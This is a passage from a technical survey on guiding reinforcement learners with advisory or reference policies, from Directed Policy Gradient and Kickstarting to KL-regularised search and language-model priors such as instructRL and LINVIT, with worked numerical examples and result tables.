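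Their solution, *Directed Policy Gradient*, moves the advice inside the policy. The network computes its own probabilities, multiplies them by the advisory policy, and rescales the product. The learner samples actions from the result, and the training updates use the same probabilities. When no advice is available, the advisory policy is uniform and has no effect.

Disagreeing with the advice carries no penalty, so the learned part can grow until it cancels any preference short of certainty. Plisnier and colleagues illustrate this with advice that gives the good action a probability of 0.01 and the bad one 0.99. A policy-gradient learner eventually gives the good action a probability close to 1 and overrides the advice. But if a value-based learner that explores at random gives the bad action a probability of even 0.001, the product of its policy and the advice selects that action about 9%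 of the time.

Overriding the advice can take a long time, because the learner rarely tries the action it needs to learn about. For example, a policy-gradient learner might have two actions, a single adjustable preference between them and a learning rate of 0.1, with the good action worth 1 point more than the bad one. If it starts out neutral, it needs about 130 average updates to overturn advice that favours the bad action by 9 to 1, about 1,080 for 99 to 1, and about 10,100 for 999 to 1. The time grows roughly in proportion to the odds. Overconfident advice therefore delays this learner far more than one that gains a fixed amount of log-odds from each trip, as in the background example, where the time grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

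Plisnier and colleagues tested the method on a 29-by-27 grid divided into five rooms with narrow doors. The learner chose which door to head for, and a program simulated the person helping it. About 1,000 pieces of advice over 1,000 episodes raised the returns from early on. The same number of punishments made no difference at first and helped only slightly by the end. In another test, 700 pieces of advice gave a marginally better policy than 10,000 punishments. Advice did better partly because a suggested action gives the learner more information than a punishment does.

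*The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper, works out how advice affects the updates. With uniform advice, they are the ordinary policy-gradient updates. If the advice is certain, they are zero, because the learned part can't change the action. A safety rule that takes full control near a table edge therefore doesn't distort what the learner knows about that area, but the learner also acquires no preferences of its own there.

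The follow-up also uses a deep Q-network as the adviser. The network learns the same task from stored experience, and its softmax policy, at a temperature of 0.1, guides the policy-gradient learner. On two navigation tasks, this combination learned much faster than PPO and two other standard methods, and slightly faster at the start than the deep Q-network alone. This reverses the roles in Advise, because the Q-values now supply the outside policy.

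In a third experiment, the adviser was a policy trained on a similar grid with two doors in different places. Plisnier and colleagues added 1 to each of its probabilities before multiplying, so even a certain adviser could favour an action by only 2 to 1, the same effect as half a net label at C = 0.8. Learning with this weak advice was still much faster than learning from scratch. A learner that started from the old policy had great difficulty adjusting to the moved doors.

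### Kickstarting with a weight that fades

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used a trained agent, the teacher, as the reference for a new one, the student. At every step, the method penalized the student's policy for differing from what the teacher would have done in the same situation. The weight of this penalty could change during training.

Their penalty is the cross-entropy from teacher to student, which differs from $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. This reverses the order of the policies in the usual penalty, so the exponential formula no longer gives the exact optimum. The penalty becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to an action the teacher takes, but stays finite if the student takes an action the teacher never would, which makes it easier for the student to go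 beyond its teacher.

The researchers tested the method on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with scores capped at 100, the human level. The teacher was a small network that had scored 39.7, and the students were larger. The table gives the students' scores after 10 billion frames. The middle column, which is not in the original paper, gives the weight summed over all of training.

| Weight on the teacher | Weight × billions of frames | Final score |
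|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.9 |
| 1, falling to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 59.4 |
| 1, falling to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 60.8 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 60.5 |
| 1, falling to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 53.1 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 51.5 |
| 2, falling to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 40.8 |

A constant weight kept the students close to their teacher's level, about 10 points below students without a teacher. But early in training, after 1 billion frames, the student with a constant weight of 1 was ahead of the student without a teacher, by 40.0 to 31.1, so judging the setting by early progress would have led to a bad choice. Among the fading schedules, the total weight predicts the final score better than the starting weight or the duration.

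Schmitt and colleagues noted that nobody could have known in advance how quickly to reduce the weight. So they also tried *population-based training*, in which many students learn in parallel and the weaker ones periodically copy the networks and settings of the stronger ones. This reached 56.9, and the weight was almost negligible after 2 billion frames.

With a specialist teacher for each task, the students reached 73.8. One specialist had failed to learn its own task, and its weight quickly fell to zero. In effect, this identified the unreliable adviser, though it required comparing the results of whole training runs across the population. *REPAINT* (2020), a later method for transferring skills between tasks, likewise starts with a large weight on the teacher and lets it fall to zero.

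### Staying close to human play

Fading the penalty makes sense when the reference policy is only there to speed up early learning. In a game that requires cooperation, a designer may want to keep the penalty, because other people's habits determine which moves work.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues trained policies to imitate human players, then added a search that looked ahead for better moves but was penalized for straying from the imitation policy. In chess, a policy imitating players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3%, but a weaker penalty lowered it to 52.4%. The pattern was the same in Go. With some settings, search predicted human moves better than the imitation policy alone and also beat it in more than 90% of games. A little reward-seeking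 made the program more human-like because people plan ahead too.

Diplomacy is a harder case. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and they usually need one another's support. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the version in which players can't talk. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans with the policy

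$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\kappa + \beta}\right)$$

where the reference imitates human players and κ is a temperature that shrinks as planning continues. When κ reaches zero, this is the formula for $\pi^*$ again. The temperature affects how sharply the policy chooses but not which action it prefers, since the Q-gap needed to overturn the reference depends only on β.

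When Diplodocus plans, it assumes that each player's β is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, rather than a single value. On a scoring scale of 0 to 1, a player with a β of 0.1 would need to gain 0.46 to prefer a move that the human policy disfavours by 99 to 1. At 0.0001, a gain of 0.0005 is enough. The agent therefore allows for opponents who mostly follow the human policy and for opponents who mostly pursue a higher score. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a β of 0.0001, so the human policy has little influence on them.

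Two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% in games against a mixed population of programs, where an average player would score 14%. An agent that started training from the human policy but had no penalty scored 15%, and such agents drifted further from human play as training continued. The influence of a good starting policy faded during training, as that of good initial Q-values does, but the influence of a permanent penalty lasted.

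The researchers also ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. An agent that had learned the best reply to the human imitation policy averaged 23%, and one trained without human data averaged 13%. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people or the agent that averaged 23%.

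### References that are too sure of themselves

A penalty for leaving a reference policy is only as sensible as the reference's confidence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that a common way of building references gets their confidence badly wrong.

In robot control, an action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the forces on each joint, and a policy is often a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. Designers can train a neural network to imitate an expert's demonstrations and use it as the reference policy. The network's variance collapsed to nearly zero in states the expert never visited, where it should have been high, so the network recommended arbitrary actions with great confidence.

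The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

where μ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two means and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2$ is the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at a variance of 0.001. The updates to the learner grow in the same way. When Rudner and colleagues kept the reference's means the same and reduced only its variance, the updates exploded and performance dampened or collapsed.

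Using a *Gaussian process* as the reference solved the problem, because this kind of model becomes less certain further from its data. Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the penalty but still pulls the learner towards poor actions in unfamiliar states, and groups of networks weren't reliable enough. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the researchers gave every reference the same means, so that only the variances differed. The means succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. Learners succeeded at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks, and nearly 100% with variances from the Gaussian process.

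Advise in its original form avoids this failure because its feedback policy is flat in states without labels, but it can't generalise to similar states. The Gaussian process does generalise, and its uncertainty still grows away from its data. It is slower, however, taking 47 seconds instead of 12 for each stage of training with 15,000 data points.

### Keeping, removing or refreshing the reference

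The same question arises in training language models, where the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, compared three options on dialogue and programming tasks with a model of 3 billion parameters. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off early. Without one, the reward rose at first but then suddenly dropped as the model's outputs degenerated. The third option was a moving target. The researchers prompted the original model to make minimal corrections to the learner's latest answer, and trained the learner towards the corrected version if it earned more reward. The reward then kept rising. (The next section covers references made by prompting.)

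This is evidence against a fixed reference at the strength tested, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of moving the reference, because the corrected answers also gave the learner new examples that had scored better than its own. An ordinary KL penalty doesn't provide such examples.

Removing the reference doesn't always cause a collapse. Mittal and colleagues trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Lower values of β gave better and more stable results, and training on the reward alone was stable. The instability came from training the model to favor answers that were already probable under the original model. The most probable of these tend to be short, so a learner trained only to produce probable answers fell from 63.5% to 19.6% on one benchmark as training continued. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, and together they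 suggest that a designer has to test whether a task needs a reference.

A designer can also *refresh* the reference by replacing it with the current policy from time to time. Linghua Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, derives what this does in an idealised case where the learner reaches the optimum before each refresh. The first phase ends at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, up to rescaling, where $R$ is the reward for a complete answer. If that becomes the new reference, the next phase multiplies it by $e^{R/\beta}$ again. After $m$ refreshes, the policy is

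$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(m+1)R(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/(m + 1). Repeated refreshes therefore act like a smaller β, even though the penalty in each phase is as strong as before. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, β is 0.5, and the original model is right 1% of the time. The first phase raises this to 7%. One refresh brings it to 36%, two to 80% and three to 97%. No single phase could have moved that far from its own reference, but the original advice ends up with almost no influence over whether answers are correct. Its preferences among equally good answers survive, and any answer to which the original model gives zero probability stays at zero.

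Zhang's own method, ELGO, refreshes the reference only when the learner has nearly caught up. It trains a *looped* language model, which passes each token through the same layers several times, and builds the reference by exaggerating the difference between the first pass and the last. Rebuilding the reference at every step would compound the exaggeration, with no stable end point. A fixed reference would soon stop helping the learner and only hold it back. ELGO therefore checks every five steps whether the learner's divergence from the reference has fallen below a threshold. After 100 training steps, ELGO averaged 64.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for training on the reward alone. The comparison tests the exaggerated reference and the refreshing together, so it doesn't show how much refreshing contributed.

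At the far end of this range, the method in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* penalises the learner for moving away from whichever recent version of its policy collected the data. This penalty limits the size of each update but doesn't preserve anyone's advice.

A reference can also change because its source improves. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, trained simulated robots with a planner that searches for good actions at each step. The learner's policy guides the search, so the planner gets better as the learner does, and the planner's choices serve as the reference for the policy. Intermediate penalty weights worked better than ignoring the planner or copying it. But planning takes a lot of computation, so learners often reuse the planner's stored choices, many of which come from older and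 weaker versions of it. Serra-Gomez and colleagues reduced the resulting noise by training a separate network to summarise the planner's choices and using it as the reference.

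## Language models prompted with instructions as the reference policy

The reference policies in the previous section mostly came from trained agents, records of human play or earlier versions of the learner. A designer can also describe the desired behaviour in words and let a language model turn the description into preferences over actions.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, built a direct predecessor, which needed training data instead of a prompt. They replaced the "right" and "wrong" labels of policy shaping with written advice about Frogger. The data were 1,935 explanations that online workers had given for particular moves. One network learned to write advice for a new screen, much as other networks write captions for photographs. A second network read the screen and the advice and gave each action a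 score. The system then combined these scores, $A_{\text{adv}}$, with the scores $A_{\text{exp}}$ of a PPO learner that trained on reward:

$$\pi = \text{softmax}\big(\alpha A_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)A_{\text{exp}}\big)$$

The weight α fell by 0.2 every 2,000 episodes and reached zero after about 6,000, so the learner played the last 4,500 episodes without advice.

When the reward also included points for moving up the screen, the learner without advice struggled for 3,000 episodes but eventually matched the advised learner, so the advice only made learning faster. When the reward was only 400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, the learner without advice learned to stand still. The advised learner reached the goal and kept doing so after the advice stopped. In this case, the advice changed the final policy by getting the learner out of a local optimum.

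When a task has several equally good policies, advice can also determine which one the learner adopts. Tasrin and colleagues would have needed new explanations and new training to change the strategy in their system. With a prompted model, a designer can change it by rewriting a sentence.

### Turning a prompt into probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, while a reinforcement learner needs probabilities for actions. There are three common ways to get from one to the other:

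- **Score the name of each action.** The system multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the name, then rescales over the allowed actions. This can penalise long names. A three-token name with a probability of 0.5 for each token gets 0.125, less than a one-token name at 0.2.
- **Ask about each action.** The system asks whether the learner should take the action, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This takes one call per action, which *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) criticises as inefficient when there are many actions.
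- **Let the model write freely.** A simple rule matches the answer to an allowed action, and repeated samples approximate a distribution.

The choice of method can greatly affect the success rate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the first and third methods on household tasks in a text game, using the same model. The model succeeded in 19% of tasks with free writing and in none with scoring names.

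But their scoring formula probably explains much of this gap. It applies a softmax to the probability $p$ of each name, so each action gets a weight of $e^p$. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, no action can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. Long names all have probabilities near zero, so the distribution over actions is almost uniform. Dividing each $p$ by the sum of all the probabilities would have kept the ratios between them.

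### Choosing between equally good policies

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a prompted model to choose between good policies. They wanted programs that cooperate well with people, but two programs that train together can settle on any convention that works, including ones no person would guess.

They first illustrated this with a small game. Alice sees five balls, some worth +1 and the rest −1, and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the balls, and either picks one or quits. Once Bob picks a ball, it becomes worth −1. The natural convention is that Bob picks the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. Ordinary Q-learning found policies that scored just as well but followed arbitrary codes.

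The researchers then gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". At each turn, a program added Alice's latest number to the prompt, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored the possible replies. Bob learned the natural convention in all ten runs. He learned when to quit from reward, since the prompt included only the latest of Alice's numbers and GPT-J's scores could not have reflected when to stop.

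Their method, *instructRL*, has two versions. In the Q-learning version, apart from occasional random exploration, the learner picks

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \lambda \ln p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the prompted reference policy and λ has the role that β had in the previous section. This is the same way of choosing as in action biasing, but the update is different. It uses the Q-value of the action that this rule would pick in the next state, so the learned values take account of the prior's effect on later choices. The PPO version subtracts λ times the KL divergence from $p_{\text{LLM}}$.

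The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colour or rank of cards, and score a point for each card played in the right order, up to 25. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of 0. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card", though the opposite convention is equally reasonable.

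The instruction for the colour convention told the learner to play cards whose colour its partner had just named, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. The instruction for the rank convention was the same, with "rank" in place of "colour". For every combination of the partner's last move and a possible reply, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the learner should make that reply. They stored the answers before training, and the model calls for the whole project cost about $200.

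The researchers gave each action a *logit*, or score before the softmax, of 1 if "yes" was more probable than "no", and 0 otherwise. They discarded the exact probabilities because these favored some actions over others for irrelevant reasons. For example, after a hint about two other cards, the model gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing one unhinted card and under 0.01% for playing others.

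### How little influence the prior needed

With these logits, the softmax makes a "yes" action $e$ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as a "no" action, so their log-probabilities differ by 1. In the Q-learning version, λ started at 0.15, so the prior could at first outweigh only differences in Q-values below 0.15, about a seventh of the value of one played card. In Advise's terms, each "yes" counted as much as one net label from a trainer with a consistency of 0.73.

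Hu and Sadigh then halved λ every 50,000 training batches. In the last 50,000 of the 250,000 batches, the prior could overturn only differences below 0.01. The PPO version doubled the logits and started with a λ of 0.05, so the corresponding limit fell from 0.1 to 0.02 over training.

Even this weak prior determined the convention. The instructed learners relied heavily on the type of hint named in their instruction, while ordinary Q-learning used a mixture. The prior was probably enough because the two conventions were nearly tied at the start. All the learners began from a policy that could play Hanabi and used both types of hint but followed no convention. Once one player starts to respond to colour hints, giving them becomes more valuable to the other, so a small early bias can grow until it persists without the prior. The experiment doesn't show that such a weak prior would work on learners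 that start from scratch.

Following an instruction cost little. These are average scores when each program played with a copy of itself:

| Learning method | No instruction | Colour instruction | Rank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the uninstructed Q-learner, one with an instructed learner whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed learner after reading its instruction. The last column below is not in the original paper, but can be calculated because lost games score 0.

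| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding lost games. The program trained on an instruction was a better partner only for people who had read that instruction. Those who hadn't did no better with it than with the uninstructed learner. Reading a description of the uninstructed learner's habits might also have helped, but the trial did not test this. Those habits were a mixture and would have been harder to describe in a sentence or two.

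### Errors in the prior

GPT-3.5 answered all 3,852 questions correctly under the original instructions, which the researchers had refined. With simpler wording, it made about 110 mistakes, or 3%. For the colour instruction, almost all the mistakes came after a rank hint, when the model often recommended playing a card that the learner should not have played. These mistakes had a common cause, whereas Advise assumes that mistakes are independent. Still, when learners trained on the simpler instructions played with the original learners, they scored only about 0.05 points less than pairs of original learners did.

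In another test, Hu and Sadigh reversed randomly chosen answers in the prior. Learners trained with 10 to 15% of the answers reversed showed no noticeable drop in score when they played with learners trained on the correct prior. Scores fell when more answers were reversed. The prior's weakness helps explain this tolerance, because a wrong "yes" could add at most 0.15 to an action's advantage, and reward could correct any mistake that lost more reward than that.

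The prior was much less useful when the researchers added it only after training. They added $\lambda \ln p_{\text{LLM}}$ to the finished Q-learner's fixed Q-values. The learner's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as λ rose. With instructed partners, its score rose slightly at small values of λ, from 21.13 to 21.30 for the rank convention and from 21.86 to 22.04 for the colour convention. The fixed Q-values still described play under the old habits, so they were a poor guide to play after a move that the prior had changed. When the prior was present during training, both players could adapt to the convention.

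### How much data a good prior can save

A prompted prior can also help a learner find a good policy with less experience. *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with an algorithm, LINVIT, that estimates from experience how the environment works, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and plans with a KL penalty for deviating from the language model's policy.

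Their theorem depends on $D$, the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the model's policy, summed over the steps of an episode. If the optimal policy is deterministic, each step adds ln(1/p), where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the optimal action. Over ten steps, $D$ is 2.2 if $p$ is 0.8 at every step, and 16.1 if $p$ is 0.2.

After $T$ episodes, the proof limits the reward the learner loses, compared with the optimal policy, to

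$$\lambda D + \frac{B}{\lambda T}$$

where $B$ depends mainly on the numbers of states, actions and steps. The first term is the cost of the penalty. The optimal policy would pay a penalty of λD, so the best policy under the penalty can't earn less than the optimal policy by more than that amount. The second term is the cost of imperfect learning. A heavier penalty reduces it, because errors in the estimated values then have less effect on the policy.

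To keep the total loss below ε, we can allow each term half of it:

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{2D}, \qquad T = \frac{4BD}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of episodes is proportional to $D$, so the model with a probability of 0.2 needs about seven times as many as the model with 0.8. (The printed theorem omits $D$ from the formula for $T$, but the inequality in the proof and the paper's explanation include it.) If the tolerated loss is 0.1, λ should be about 0.022 for the better model and 0.003 for the worse one. A designer can use a heavier penalty for leaving a good reference because the best policy under that penalty is still close to the true optimum.

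This is the same principle as giving more weight to labels from a more consistent trainer. The tolerated loss also determines how much reward a unit of log-odds is worth, which the designer can't learn by checking the adviser alone. But the designer still needs $D$, and calculating it requires the optimal policy. If the model gives zero probability to an action that the optimal policy takes, $D$ is infinite and the formula sets λ to zero.

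The theorem supports this trade-off better than it supports any particular number of episodes. $B$ grows with the sixth power of the episode's length and the fourth power of the number of actions, so the limit is enormous even for small tasks. The printed exploration bonus is also wrong, because it takes the larger of a constant and a term that shrinks with experience, and so would never fall below that constant. It should take the smaller of the two for the argument to work.

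### Why the practical version drops the logarithm

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simplified version, SLINVIT, which searches a few steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the highest

$$\hat V(s') + \lambda \sum_h \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a_h \mid s_h)$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state at the end of the sequence. The KL penalty would have used the logarithm of each probability. The researchers removed it for stability, and to keep this term on a similar scale to rewards between 0 and 1. With the logarithm, an action with a probability of 0.0001 loses 9.2λ, and one with a probability of zero can never win. Without it, the best and worst possible actions differ by only λ.

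The change protects the learner from a model that is confidently wrong, but it also discards information. The difference between probabilities of 1% and 0.01% falls from 4.6λ to about 0.01λ, so the model's probabilities discourage a terrible action hardly more than an unlikely one. The theorem also no longer applies, because the sum of probabilities isn't a KL penalty.

SLINVIT completed 97% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, compared with 92.5% for the best of the other systems. On a test of writing database queries, it succeeded in 70.6% of cases, compared with 58.7%. These results don't isolate the effect of the prior, because SLINVIT also searched several actions suggested by the model, and in ALFWorld it measured progress with code that the model wrote and a person checked. SLINVIT is a planner that uses the model's suggestions, and the experiments did not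 test LINVIT's learning procedure.

### Proposals as a prior

Yan and colleagues derive the KL-regularised optimum from Bayes' theorem. They treat the model's policy as the prior over actions, and $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ as proportional to the likelihood that an action leads to success. Multiplying the two gives the formula from the previous section, with α as the penalty coefficient. To avoid computing every action's probability, they sample $k$ suggestions from the model and choose among them by a softmax over their Q-values. The prior enters through the sampling, because actions the model favours appear more often among the suggestions. They prove that this procedure approaches the formula as $k$ grows.

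They mostly used five suggestions ($k = 5$), which makes the prior much stronger than α alone would. In ALFWorld, success was worth 1 point and α was 0.01, so under the exact formula a gain of only 0.046 points would be enough to overturn a preference of 99 to 1. But an action to which the model gives a probability of 1% appears among five suggestions only 4.9% of the time, so the learner can take it on at most 4.9% of visits, however valuable it is. The limit rises to 14% with 15 suggestions, but more evidence about reward can't raise it.

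The same restriction makes learning easier when the suggestions are good. In a cooking game, the researchers trained learners on fixed records of past play. With about 1,000 recorded steps, a standard method earned 0.32, which meant chopping the vegetables without delivering the salad. A learner given the same records and the model's suggestions earned 1.01 and usually delivered it. The standard method still earned 0.32 with 12,000 steps and succeeded only with 24,000, earning 1.33. The paper's claim that the prior reduced the data needed by over 90% is based on this comparison.

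The next table gives success rates in ALFWorld for a learner trained on recorded play with five suggestions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. The researchers then varied the model and the number of suggestions without retraining the Q-function. With one suggestion, the Q-function has no influence.

| Model and tasks | 1 suggestion | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, training tasks | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
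| 7 billion, new tasks | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 billion, training tasks | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 billion, new tasks | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The smaller model gained most from additional suggestions, probably because its first few included the right action less often. The larger model stopped gaining at about ten suggestions. More suggestions also add actions that were rare in the Q-function's training data and that it may overvalue.

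Yan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to a PPO learner, estimating the model's policy from five samples. The PPO version did about as well as the Q-learning version but was more sensitive to the coefficient. Estimating the policy from only one sample worked less well.

### Weighting advice by the model's uncertainty

A model might be reliable in some states and not in others, so a single weight may be too crude. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) sets the weight separately in each state. The adviser was BERT, a small language model trained on 21,500 examples of correct moves in a grid world with a key and a door. It read a written description of the state and chose the correct move about 90% of the time.

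To estimate its uncertainty, they ran the model several times on the same description, switching off a random 10% of its units each time, and averaged the resulting policies. They then computed the *entropy* $H$ of the average, which is 0 if one action has all the probability and, on their scale, 1 if all actions are equally likely. The learner acted on

$$\pi = (1-H)\,p_{\text{LLM}} + H\,\pi_{\text{agent}}$$

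The table gives the area under the reward curve over 3,040 episodes:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| No advice | 938 |
| Weight falling steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| Weight set by uncertainty, single run of the model | 4,240 |
| Weight set by uncertainty, average of several runs | 4,319 |

Weighting by uncertainty beat the fading schedule by 45%, while averaging several runs added only about 2%. All the experiments used the same random seed, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

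The larger difference may come from the adviser's continued control rather than from better learning. With the fading schedule, reward declined as the adviser lost influence, which suggests that the learner had learned little itself. Under the uncertainty rule, the adviser never has to give up control. If $H$ is 0.2 in some state, the adviser's policy chooses 80% of the actions there throughout training, regardless of what the learner has discovered. Testing the adviser alone, or the learner after removing the adviser, would have distinguished the two explanations.

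Entropy also measures how confident the model is, rather than how often it is right, which is what consistency means. When BERT's advice was wrong, $H$ exceeded 0.5 about 80% of the time, so the rule usually reduced the weight of bad advice. In the other 20%, the learner mostly followed the wrong advice. On a smaller grid, where BERT was more accurate, the combined system did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

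### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments, from GPT-J to Qwen-1.5, are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model should give better suggestions, and in LINVIT's terms a smaller $D$. But several recent experiments put the model's guidance somewhere other than in a KL penalty. (The next section covers language models that learn from a prompted copy of themselves.)

Many actions are hard to put into words. *LaGO* (2026) points out that action priors from language models still work only for text or for small sets of distinct actions, and instead guides the learner through the model's internal representations. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) includes the model's hints in what a PPO learner observes. The learner can then learn from reward how far to follow them, so the designer sets no weight. In a sample of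 30 hints, the model read the state correctly 76% of the time, and its reasoning was sound in 84% of those cases. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026), the model replaces the learner. It writes complete policies as code, and the system gives it the best-scoring one to improve.

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the KL-regularised formula, but only in its theory. The paper studies web agents that reuse learned procedures after a website has changed. The reference policy represents the agent's preferences among those procedures, and Q-values from recent episodes show which ones still work. The paper proves that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if the site changes slowly enough. But it measures loss against the best policy under the KL penalty, so the guarantee doesn't count any reward lost because of a bad reference.

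The practical method has a language model compare two candidate actions using evidence from the current page. It raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, came when pop-up windows blocked the original site. The method doesn't calculate the formula or learn from reward, so these results support the theory only indirectly.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) tested what happens when a learner starts from flawed advice. They prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a policy as a short program. Someone watched the program play and described any failures to the model, which needed about six corrections on the hardest task and none on the easiest. The program then supplied advice without further model calls.

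A deep Q-network used the program to guide its exploration. At the start of training, it followed the program on 25% of steps, acted randomly on another 25%, and followed its own Q-values on the rest. The program's share fell to 2.5% over the first fifth of training. The researchers compared two ways of setting the initial Q-values. The first trained them on the program's successful games, so the learner began by copying the program's actions. The second estimated how much reward tends to follow each state under the program's behaviour and gave every action in that state the same value. These initial Q-values were higher for promising states but did not favour any action within a state.

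Kadkol and Wong took a program that could perfectly find a key, open a door and pick up a box in the next room, and replaced one or two of its skills with random actions. A learner without advice earned almost nothing in 2 million steps. Learners that began by copying the flawed program did fairly well at first in most cases, then collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. When one skill was missing, they recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by the end. Learners that began with state values didn't collapse, and most reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps when one skill was missing.

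State values work like the potentials on states described earlier. Unlike the potential in Knox and Stone's experiments, these values came from the rewards that followed each state, and the program still suggested actions during exploration. The two starting methods also differed in how they estimated values and in whether they used failed games, so the experiment doesn't prove that copying actions caused the collapse.

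The flaws were also relatively mild. An agent that acts randomly near a key will eventually pick it up, and the program with that flaw still earned 0.88 on its own. A program that always walked away from the key would be a harder test, because the learner would have to discover the right action with no help from the advice.

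## Which lessons about prior strength carry over to prompts

Rules for setting the strength of advice mostly come from experiments with labels, suggested actions and trained policies. When the advice is a prompt, its strength also depends on how a language model responds to the wording. To compare the two cases, we need a number that does for a prompt what the consistency C does for a label.

### A counterpart of consistency

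A designer can read two policies off the same language model: the unprompted policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ and the prompted policy $\pi(a \mid s, \text{text})$. An exponent $w$ mixes them:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{1-w}\,\pi(a \mid s, \text{text})^{w}$$

At $w = 0$ the text has no effect, at $w = 1$ the result is the prompted policy, and above 1 the mixture amplifies the text's effect.

Bayes' theorem gives the exponent a meaning. Assume that both policies come from one coherent set of probabilities over actions and texts. Then

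$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{text}) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{text} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{text} \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so substituting this into the mixture leaves

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{text} \mid s, a)^{w}$$

The unprompted policy acts as the prior, and the text is evidence with a weight of $w$.

Suppose the unprompted model gives action 1 a probability of 0.1 and action 2 a probability of 0.9, and the prompt changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The odds of action 1 rise from 1/9 to 1.5, a factor of 13.5. If this factor is raised to the power $w$, the probability of action 1 is 0.29 at $w = 0.5$, 0.60 at $w = 1$ and 0.95 at $w = 2$.

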